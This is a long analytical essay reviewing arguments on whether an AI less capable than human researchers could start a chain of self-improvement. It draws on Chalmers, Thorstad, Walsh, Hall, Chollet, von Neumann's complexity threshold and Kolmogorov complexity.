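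Yudkowsky also observes that researchers keep building systems that search more than any earlier system of equal intelligence, and more intelligently than any earlier system that searched as much. None of those systems had started an intelligence explosion. He concludes that the next one has much less than a 50 per cent chance of starting one, though the chance that some system will do so over several decades is much higher.

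Yampolskiy guesses that the minimum intelligence for self-improvement is about human level, since people associate that level with general intelligence, but he doesn't rule out a subhuman start. He also worries that human level may be too low, because people carry their own source code in their DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. That is a fair warning about self-understanding, but an AI that designs AI would have far better access to its code than people have to theirs, and could test changes much faster.

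An early AI that designs other AIs could start with existing papers, software and chips, whereas natural selection started from nothing. But people made these for their own use, so they wouldn't suit an AI exactly. Papers leave out what a trained human reader already knows, programming languages divide programs into pieces that suit human memory, and chip designers choose which calculations to speed up according to what their customers want to run. A weak system might therefore get less out of them than a person would. But nobody has yet looked very hard for improvements that would be useful only to a machine. Yampolskiy mentions the possibility of senses built for reading source code, which a human programmer would have no use for. A subhuman designer has a better chance of finding improvements like these than ones that thousands of researchers are already looking for.

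### How long the gains last

Passing the takeoff point guarantees one better successor. Later progress depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Each series in the table below starts with a design ability of 0.5.

| Gain in each generation | Ability after 8 generations | Passes human researchers (1) | Passes twice their level (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.07 | generation 8 | generation 15 |
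| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 0.61 | never | never |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 0.65 | generation 622 | about generation 637,000 |
| 0.1% every time | 0.50 | generation 694 | generation 1,387 |

The series with steady 10 per cent gains and the one with halving gains repeat the earlier example. When the gains shrink as 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, their sum grows without limit, so design ability eventually passes any level. But each doubling takes about a thousand times as many generations as the one before. A steady gain of only 0.1 per cent does nearly as well up to human level and far better afterwards. We can therefore infer little from the size of the first gain. Someone who saw a subhuman AI produce a successor 10 per cent better than itself couldn't tell which of the first three series had begun.

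Yudkowsky introduces the same point with the first nuclear reactor, though he denies arguing by analogy. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of only 1.0006 new neutrons, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. With an average just below 1, the count would have levelled off.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers replies that his argument stipulates increases of at least δ, so McDermott would have to argue that increases of that size won't happen. Chalmers doubts that any one method would lead all the way to superintelligence, but he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He also thinks speed and numbers could do much to make up for a lack of better algorithms. In his example, a being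 that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond people even if its algorithms were no better than theirs.

After a talk, a teacher put a parody of the argument to Chalmers. If people trained a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and there would be a teaching explosion. People have trained teachers for thousands of years with no such result. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not have pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains probably limits the gains eventually. AI design may escape the limit on brains, because a designer can change the learner as well as the lessons. But a better AI designer might still not design proportionately better AIs, and Chalmers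 was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Thorstad's case against proportionality

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a meaningful notion. But he denies that their intelligence would grow quickly for long enough to far exceed that of humans.

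Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and later ones take longer to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks handing the work to AI wouldn't solve this, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it.

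Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. He adds that physical limits, or a single bottleneck, could slow the whole process of self-improvement.

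He also finds Chalmers's positive evidence unconvincing. The comparison with Turing is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

The criticism is strong against the general thesis. No one has shown that G′/G stays constant over a hundredfold increase, and research progress usually gets harder over time. The finding about computing power is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so each equal rise in a program's rating multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor.

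Falling research productivity also doesn't settle whether growth slows, because the amount of research may rise. Thorstad acknowledges that some arguments for a singularity already include falling productivity in their models. Suppose each 10 per cent gain in design ability takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, and the first takes a year. If each generation works 1.3 times as fast as the one before, a chain that starts at half the ability of human researchers passes them in about six years and reaches a hundred times their level within 13. If each generation is only 1.1 times as fast, the chain still passes human researchers in about eleven years, but takes around 1,400 to reach a hundred times their level. Judging which case is more realistic requires measuring the returns to AI research, and figures for drugs and crops are only a rough guide to those.

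The criticism has most force against the part of the chain above human level. In the invented figures, a change in assumptions that adds five years to the subhuman part adds well over a thousand years to the rest. Thorstad himself says that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A system at 0.5 has to double its ability once to equal human researchers, whereas an explosion requires many more doublings after that. One can therefore accept most of Thorstad's case and still think that a subhuman AI could improve itself to human level.

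Human ancestry provides some evidence about difficulty in this range. According to Yudkowsky, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step had been exponentially harder than the last, we would expect the intervals to lengthen sharply. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and evolving brains from cells may have little in common with writing AI software.

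The fishing comparison nevertheless suggests a problem for subhuman designers in particular. Human researchers have presumably already found most of the improvements that a designer at 0.5 could find. Such a designer would have to try many more possibilities than people have had time for, or look for improvements that people had no reason to seek.

### From better design to other abilities

Even if a subhuman AI starts the loop and design ability keeps rising, the result might be a system that is very good at designing AI and does little else. Chalmers calls this the correlation obstacle. A capacity may amplify itself without improving the other capacities that people care about, such as solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace. He regards how strongly these capacities are correlated as an open question, and notes that correlations among human abilities may not hold in artificial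 systems.

The obstacle is more serious for a specialist than for a machine that starts at human level, because the specialist has to acquire some other abilities nearly from scratch, while the human-level machine only has to improve them. For the result to be superhuman in the strict sense, G has to loosely track a long list of capacities. If it fails to track a few important ones, the resulting AI will be only narrowly superhuman.

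Chalmers answers that G doesn't have to track H directly, as long as it tracks H′, the capacity to create systems with H. In his example, better designers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems. Yampolskiy extends the idea to humour and foresees a possible explosion of funniness. Successive designers could build these funny systems without becoming funnier themselves. In the same way, a specialist AI that can't hold a conversation might build a system that can, just as engineers have built machines that play chess far better than they do themselves.

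This makes the breadth premise much more plausible, because the designer doesn't need to have the missing ability, though it still needs a way to recognise it. Chess engineers could let their programs play and count the wins. A designer with no social understanding has no such simple way to test for it in a successor. It would need an outside source of evaluation, perhaps asking people or checking the successor's predictions against records of what people did. Yampolskiy points out a related difficulty. A change often makes a system better at one thing and worse at another. If one version is better at chess and the other at poker, someone has to decide which version is the improvement. A loop that selects only for design ability could make its systems worse at any untested ability that contributes nothing to design.

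## Whether human intelligence marks a special point

None of the four premises depends on where humans fall on the scale of design ability. But if human intelligence happened to be the lowest level at which improvement can lead to further improvement, the process still couldn't start with an AI less intelligent than humans. Several writers think human intelligence is special in roughly this way, for example because the human mind is universal or because humans are capable of culture. Others think human intelligence seems special only to humans.

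### The anthropocentric argument

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh raises six objections to a runaway process, one of which he calls the "anthropocentric" argument. He places human intelligence on a wide spectrum from the cockroach through the mouse to people. People also vary in intelligence, and writers who expect a takeoff at the human level rarely make clear whether a machine has to exceed the average person or the smartest person ever. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence isn't special, much as Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. He sees no reason to suppose that rapid improvement begins once machines pass the human level.

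Walsh means this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, although he is not sceptical about AI in general. In 2016, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. He also grants that some level of intelligence could be a tipping point. If so, his argument doesn't count against an explosion. It removes one reason for expecting the tipping point at human level, so the point could lie above or below that level. Anyone who uses Walsh's premise to argue that human-level AI won't set off an explosion should accept that the premise doesn't rule out a weaker AI doing so.

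The Copernican premise doesn't make a low tipping point likely either. Where that point lies depends on facts about AI design, which the premise doesn't address.

Walsh's argument also requires human intelligence to be a point on a spectrum. He assumes that intelligence is measurable, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute. If they are right, there is no such point. But designing AI could still require some particular ability that people have and other animals lack.

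Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reply to Walsh with an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. In bacteria, evolution produces both the hardware and the software. In people, evolution still produces the hardware, but they can improve their own software, as a child does by going to school. An artificial general intelligence would belong to a third stage, in which designers produce both, and this might allow unusually fast development. Being open to redesign could well matter, but it isn't a level of intelligence, since a chess program also has designed hardware and software. If this openness is what makes fast improvement possible, subhuman AI has always had the advantage and has lacked only a good enough designer.

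### How wide the human range is

The more people differ in intelligence, the more it matters which human a machine has to match. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, with the last two close together, and it continues far past Einstein. On such a scale, a machine might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January, to use an example from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex).

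If the human range is that narrow, AI would pass the level of an average person and Einstein's level at almost the same time, so history would be nearly the same whichever one was the takeoff point. If the range is wide, AI could remain a worse designer than the best people for decades, which would give it much more time to start improving itself before it matched them.

Alexander used to find the narrow picture convincing, but changed his mind when he saw data that Katja Grace had gathered at AI Impacts. Machines have usually taken a long time to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years, though the early ratings come from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The crossing began in 1957, when a program could play a complete game at a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. It ended in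 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, a rating that no human had matched by 2020. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the better player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives over 30 years, ending in 2017. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for English draughts, and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, in which machines had reached only a high professional level by the end of that period.

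The chess figures also provide a rough check on whether progress changes at human level. The best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, when it reached 3558. So the rate of improvement hardly changed as chess programs overtook the best humans. Walsh would predict this, but chess had no design loop, since people designed each new program. The ratings that programs earn against one another are also not strictly comparable with human ratings.

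AI has crossed the human range faster in some tasks. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried to name the objects in pictures, with five guesses at each, and their median error rate was 19 per cent. One neural network achieved 15.3 per cent in 2012, and another achieved 4.5 per cent in 2015, slightly better than the more accurate of two trained people. But hardly anyone practises this task, so nobody knows how well a human champion would do, and the true range may be wider. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that systems for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

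One of Alexander's readers points out that the sample is biased, because people hold contests between humans and computers only where either side could win. People don't hold such contests in long multiplication, where machines crossed the human range almost as soon as they existed. Each system in these examples also did only one task, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* allows that general intelligence may behave differently.

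The narrow picture is appealing largely because human brains are so alike. Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that this similarity is little evidence of how hard the range is to cross. Her example is a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. The slow ones have something broken, such as a fuel tank, and an afternoon's repair could make them fast. Someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles per hour might need two centuries to reach the same speed. In the same way, less intelligent people may have the same good design as a genius, but with more harmful mutations. Because new mutations keep arising and natural selection removes them only gradually, people would vary in intelligence however hard it was to improve on the design.

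Alexander thinks mutations may explain the gap between an average person and Einstein, but not why that gap isn't trivial compared with the one between a mouse and an average person. He suggests that people may be so far beyond other animals that even the variation among them is large. On a hypothetical scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would then need another 45 at the same rate to reach Einstein's. Alexander finds little comfort in this, because it would also mean that evolution made people vastly more intelligent in a short time. Intelligence might then be like a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

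Another of Alexander's explanations matters more for an AI that starts below human intelligence. Computers may spend little time at a general human level. Instead, they may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and average out within the human range. For years after Deep Blue's victory, humans could still beat chess computers at parts of the game. Alexander still finds it surprising that the average falls in that range so often. But if he is right about the unevenness, then for much of the time machines spend "crossing the human range," they are uneven in the way a specialist designer would have to be.

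Human ability at AI research probably varies widely, since most people can't do it at all. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise claims that the median practitioner of many cognitive tasks is much closer to a beginner than to the best. A machine could therefore spend years better than the median AI researcher but far worse than the best. If takeoff started during that period, whether it had started above or below human level would depend on which humans the machine was compared with.

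### Universality

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to this objection of Walsh's that some experts consider human level special because of the Church-Turing thesis, not because of bias in favour of humans. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. According to the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute a function of the natural numbers if and only if some Turing machine can. Yampolskiy concludes from this that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program and which he calls a very special machine. He notes that experts still disagree about whether the thesis is provable.

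Universality of this kind can't put the threshold at human level, because machines have had it for a long time. A home computer from 1980 can run any program, given enough memory and time. The thesis also concerns a person who follows rules with pencil and paper and contributes no ideas. Given a program for a superhuman AI, such a person could carry out every step without knowing what it was for. A designer has to find the program, which is a different skill.

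A universal system can still be hopelessly slow in practice. Alexander imagines a girl with an expensive gaming computer on which her parents have locked everything except *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it performs a couple of operations per second. He uses the example to suggest why people can be so bad at chess despite having enormously complex brains. A subhuman AI might be able to do AI research only by a similarly roundabout route.

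Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about how far speed and patience could make up for lower intelligence. Walsh says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play a decent game, because its neural network is very similar to a human's, but he admits that nobody can know without testing this on an accurately simulated dog. If Walsh's dog is a good model of weak designers, neither speed nor numbers would be enough for them to start the loop.

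The physicist David Deutsch argues for a stronger kind of universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He regards people as universal explainers, able to create an explanation of anything that has one. He thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it. If AI design needs new explanations, an AI without the ability could make only improvements that fit within ideas people supply.

The ability to create explanations could be a threshold, but an AI might pass it while still being less intelligent than humans. For example, it might be unable to recognise a face or remember last week. The ability is also not enough to design an AI, since Deutsch would count nearly everyone who has ever lived as a universal explainer, and very few of them could have designed one. It may not be necessary either, because natural selection produced brains without creating explanations.

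Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks more directly whether there is a level of capability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it. He calls this hypothetical level "universality" and distinguishes it from the ability to build an equal. A person might be able to build a human-level AI, and that AI might be able to build another, even if neither could build anything more capable.

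Hall first sets out the case against universality. Animals learn, but they all seem to reach a limit, and he is confident that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. People also mature into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and no individual shows runaway improvement. The more theoretical argument is that every learning system needs built-in expectations about what it will find, and the stronger these are, the faster it learns but the narrower the range of things it can learn. A system that learns fast enough to be useful may therefore always be limited in what it can learn.

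Hall finds a stronger case for the other side in the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, die and get stuck in their assumptions, but others start with different assumptions, and Hall sees no upper limit on what the whole community can learn. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates such a community. But he suggests that the average individual is just below the level of universality, since a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, whereas one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off. Hall concludes that AI can improve without limit only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

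This would put the threshold well above the average person, which counts against a crowd of mediocre designers succeeding but not necessarily against a specialist. Hall admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, and that IQ only correlates with it in people, which is little guide to machines. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming has since become one of the strengths of AI systems that still fall short of human level in other ways.

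His best example also weakens the link between universality and individual intelligence. If a community can be universal when most people are not, some of its power must come from its shared memory and variety of approaches. A community of AIs could have a better shared memory than any human one, although copies of one model might have much less variety. Its members would still need some minimum ability, since even large numbers of chimpanzees do no science.

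### Culture and language

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about five million years ago and have almost the same genes, yet their histories could hardly be more different. Hall points out that there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world and that human births could replace them all in about eight hours. He infers that people crossed some "mental watershed". Whatever it was, it can't have been brain size alone. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than those of modern humans, but by Hall's account their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. (He warns that his information about Neanderthals was already out of date.)

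The threshold humans crossed may have been cultural. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human dominance to know-how that accumulates over generations and that no individual could work out alone. Lost European explorers, for example, have starved in places where the local people lived well. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave chimpanzees, orang-utans and two-year-old children the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on questions about space, quantities and causes, but far better on learning from others and communicating. Although the study didn't test human adults, its results suggest that the human advantage begins with a talent for learning from other people.

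A small calculation shows how culture could produce a threshold. Suppose each generation of an animal species invents five useful tricks and forgets a tenth of those it inherits. The number of tricks can never rise above 50, because at that point the animals forget as many as they invent. A less inventive species that invents only two tricks per generation but forgets just one in a hundred can reach 200. A species that forgets nothing has no ceiling, even if it invents only one trick per generation. A modest improvement in how well animals pass on knowledge can therefore matter more than a large difference in how clever they are.

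Machines don't have to cross this threshold the way people did. A program can pass everything it has learned to an exact copy, and a language model starts with much of what people have written down. So a subhuman AI might gain the human advantage with little effort. But the calculation assumes that each generation invents something. If an AI can absorb human knowledge but can't add to it, exact copying will only preserve what it was given. The tricks may also get harder to invent, and exact copies preserve mistakes too.

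If culture explains the human advantage, the jump from apes to people may also be a poor guide to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology, science and accumulating culture partly because evolution was not selecting their ancestors for these abilities. Once the abilities became useful to early humans, selection favoured them, and the change looks abrupt. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every generation of systems more useful, so they should get systems that are somewhat useful for research before they get ones that are very useful. On this view, AI could begin to contribute to research before it reaches human level, although Christiano's argument doesn't establish that a system with only some research ability can improve on itself.

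A commenter on Grace's post about rocket cars suspected that general intelligence is not much use to an animal until it is close to human level. Grace replied that animals would then fall into two groups, as they do with flight, where some fly well and most don't fly at all. Instead, they seem to cover a whole range of intelligence, though she wasn't certain. If she is right, intelligence was already worth having well below human level, at least for the things animals do.

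### Self-reference

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a more formal counterpart to Yampolskiy's worry that people don't understand their own design. It proposes an "introspection threshold" for recursive self-improvement, modeled on John von Neumann's complexity threshold, below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Introspection here means a system's capacity to simulate its own operation, and the definition doesn't include consciousness.

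Their construction starts from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved about programs. Take any procedure that turns one program's source code into another's and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that there is a program that behaves in exactly the same way as its own transformed version. Zhang and colleagues apply this to a procedure with three stages:

f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

Here f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates what happened, and M modifies the program's code in response. The theorem then yields a program that simulates itself, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of its own code. If the new version has the same structure, it can repeat the process, and so on. The limit of T steps is necessary because some programs run forever, and without it the procedure would never reach the evaluation of those programs.

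Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the first system in the series has this structure. They prove that, with suitable choices of V and M, such a program could turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. They also prove that a self-contained program needs a description of itself to have complete control over its own modification. Neither result guarantees that the modifications will be improvements. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change makes a program better, so Zhang and colleagues judge programs only by what the programs do within the T steps.

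Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold and credit them only with "quasi-introspection". The models can partly assess their own abilities, but they predict their own behaviour poorly and do not reliably detect their own errors. When they revise their own work, it usually stops improving after a few rounds. There is also no established evidence that they can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

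A threshold of this kind has little to do with human-level intelligence. A very short program can print its own source code, but people can't read the wiring of their own brains, so they would fail the formal test too. Human engineers have still kept improving AI, because they are working on something other than themselves. An AI designing a successor needs a description of the successor, such as its training code and data, but it can get one without simulating itself. It also doesn't need to understand every weight, since engineers work by changing the training procedure and testing the resulting model.

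The conjecture is more plausible for a system that rewrites itself without outside help. Zhang and colleagues allow that systems below the threshold may still improve partially or with external support, and a chain of AI designers with an external evaluator would have such support. They also leave open whether the threshold is sharp or self-improvement gets gradually better as introspection improves.

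### The only known designers of AI

A simpler argument that human intelligence is special is that people are the only creatures on Earth that design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes people are intelligent enough to design an AI that could start a runaway process, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. They may not be. Even if they can design a superhuman AI, he adds, that AI may not be able to start the process either.

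Walsh is right about the argument in this form, but the observation still supports a more limited conclusion. People can design AI systems and chimpanzees can't, so this ability begins somewhere between the two. No living species falls between them, so the ability could begin just above the chimpanzee or not until the level of a good engineer. Chimpanzees are also poor evidence about AI systems that are strong in some abilities and weak in others. A chimpanzee is worse than a person at language, mathematics and planning, so its failure doesn't show which of these abilities an AI could lack and still design AI systems.

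In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that they filled this role because they got there first. Biological evolution is slow compared with the growth of technology, so the first species intelligent enough to start such a civilisation would do so before it had time to become much more intelligent. Human intelligence would then be close to that threshold for a reason unrelated to vanity, and the comparison with Copernicus would be misleading.

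But starting a civilisation is a different task from designing AI. The first species to do it had to find food, raise children and invent writing, without libraries or computers. People 30,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today and were nowhere near building an AI. The changes since then have mostly been in knowledge and tools, which an AI designing another AI would have from the start. Using them may take less ability than creating them did, but we can't tell from human history how much less.

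### Human level as a practical marker

Human-level intelligence can matter for practical reasons even if it is not a natural threshold. Once a machine can do everything a human researcher does at a lower price, a laboratory can expand its research staff by buying computers. Copying a program takes minutes, while raising and educating a new researcher takes more than twenty years, so research could then speed up a great deal. If human researchers were only half as good as they are, machines would need to be only half as good to bring about the same change. The change is unlikely to come all at once, since machines can take over some research tasks long before others.

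Human level may also matter because language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes plenty of work at or below the level of human experts but none above it. Progress might therefore slow near human level, making it a plateau rather than a tipping point. Go offers a partial counterexample. Grace notes that in October 2017 the AI company DeepMind revealed a version of its program AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. But Go has rules that determine who won, and an AI designer seldom has such a clear way to evaluate its work.

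The human level can also rise. AI Impacts thinks chess programs have probably raised the record human chess rating, because top players learn from them. AI researchers who work with AI may improve in the same way. For years, an AI system could then remain a worse designer than the people who use it, even as both improve.

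## Whether a designer can produce something more capable than itself

The takeoff premise requires that some subhuman AI can build a better designer than itself. Several writers, drawing on history or mathematics, doubt that any designer can do this, however intelligent. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether human intelligence marks a special point, because a machine above that point couldn't build a better designer than itself either.

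### Chollet's objection

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, observes that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thinks this is because intelligence doesn't reside mainly in the brain. A gifted person 10,000 years ago couldn't read and faced few intellectual challenges, and a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". People solve hard problems with the help of books, computers, mathematics and one another. Chollet accepts that civilisation as a whole may eventually build an AI more intelligent than any single person. But he expects that AI to contribute to civilisation as people do, and to be no better able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

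In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argues that we can learn little about other kinds of mind from past individuals, because they all had nearly the same brain. Nobody had one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. He adds that sexual reproduction prevents a few individuals from having complicated mental machinery that everyone else lacks. If an ability needs ten parts and half the population carries each part, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts much. He also points out that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and that nobody could have inferred from this that humans wouldn't. One could add that hardly any of the billions of people Chollet cites ever tried to design an intelligence, since AI research began only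 in the 1950s.

The point about civilisation is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky reads it as depending on a general rule that once civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. His counterexamples from games include Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version of AlphaGo, which in three days surpassed everything people had learned about Go. Human groups can also be inefficient. Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters.

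These cases refute the general rule, so Chollet needs a reason why designing AI in particular takes a civilisation. There may well be one, because AI researchers depend partly on other people to repeat their experiments and find their mistakes, whereas AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to score its games with very little computation.

People have built machines that play chess and Go better than they do. It is still an open question whether they can build one that designs AI better than they do.

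Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He thinks progress might then be only 50 times faster, partly because the researchers would have to run smaller experiments. The figure is a guess, but it is hard to believe there would be no speed-up.

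According to Chollet, civilisation is already a self-improving system, and it has produced only linear progress. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog *Windows on Theory*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals much influence, and cites the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which physicists then use to run simulations. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has advanced linearly in recent decades, but he blames bureaucracy, and he offers the growth of the world economy as an example of a feedback loop that has been exponential.

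Barak also thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. This gives some support to the idea that a crowd of mediocre designers could produce something more capable than any of them.

Chollet's view implies that a subhuman AI could start the loop more easily, but that the loop would gain speed more slowly. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of artefacts. If AI design depends mostly on techne, a machine of modest intelligence could do much of it with human tools and knowledge. But a more intelligent successor would be only slightly better at design, because it would be using the same tools.

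A weak designer may also have better uses for its time than redesigning itself. Yampolskiy reports Hall's suggestion that an AI should do useful work and spend its earnings on better hardware or software, since it could hardly compete with a company such as Intel at making improvements. This would make the AI more capable without a loop of self-improvement. Hall's advice is sensible as long as others are better designers than the AI, as the makers of a subhuman AI would be.

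### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann's complexity threshold, on which Zhang and colleagues modelled theirs, comes from his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois. He was puzzled by two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus rules for assembling it, so its products should always be simpler than itself. The second is that living things descend from vastly simpler ancestors.

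Von Neumann concluded that both observations are right, but at different levels of complexity. An automaton below some minimum complexity can build only simpler automata, while one above it can build automata that are equally complex or more so. Yampolskiy quotes his remark that synthesis above the critical size, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". By complexity, von Neumann meant roughly how difficult and involved the things an object can do are. He couldn't measure this, so he counted parts instead. He thought the minimum would be in the millions of parts for an automaton made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he admitted that he had no good estimate.

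*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that von Neumann's machine avoids losing complexity by storing a description of a machine separately from the mechanism that reads it. The mechanism, a universal constructor, can build whatever the description specifies. If the description specifies the constructor and a device for copying descriptions, the machine reproduces. If a change in the description adds a part, the offspring will have that part and pass it on. The constructor doesn't have to be as complicated as what it builds, because the description can supply the additional complexity. The threshold applies to machines that can evolve. Replication alone is much easier, and even crystals replicate without becoming more complex.

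Later work has refined the idea. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formally proves that descendants in most cases irreversibly lose some of their ancestors' capacity to generate others, but that there is a threshold beyond which this loss can be avoided. In *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise*, Salzberg and Sayama argue that replicators much simpler than von Neumann's may satisfy scaled-down versions of his conditions for the growth of complexity.

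Von Neumann's argument therefore undermines the general claim that nothing can make anything more complex than itself. It also gives no reason to put the threshold near human intelligence. Bacteria are above the threshold, since they have complex descendants. In software, an ordinary computer serves as the constructor, because it will copy and run any program written for it. But a constructor only carries out a description. For a machine that designs AI, nearly all the difficulty is in finding a better description than the one it already has, and von Neumann's argument doesn't establish how intelligent the machine must be to do that.

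### How much information a program can add

A different objection uses a more precise notion of complexity, called Kolmogorov complexity. As the essay *Complexity and Intelligence* explains, the Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the size of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a tiny program can print it. The results of a million coin flips will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them.

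Suppose that a program P, with no input from outside, writes a successor Q. Anyone who has P can get Q by running it, so the instruction "run P and keep the output" is a complete description of Q. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c is the small fixed cost of stating the instruction, then

K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c.

Yampolskiy cites the stronger but false claim that a machine can never output one more complex than itself. On the SL4 mailing list, McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. Some of the descendants must therefore be more complex than the original.

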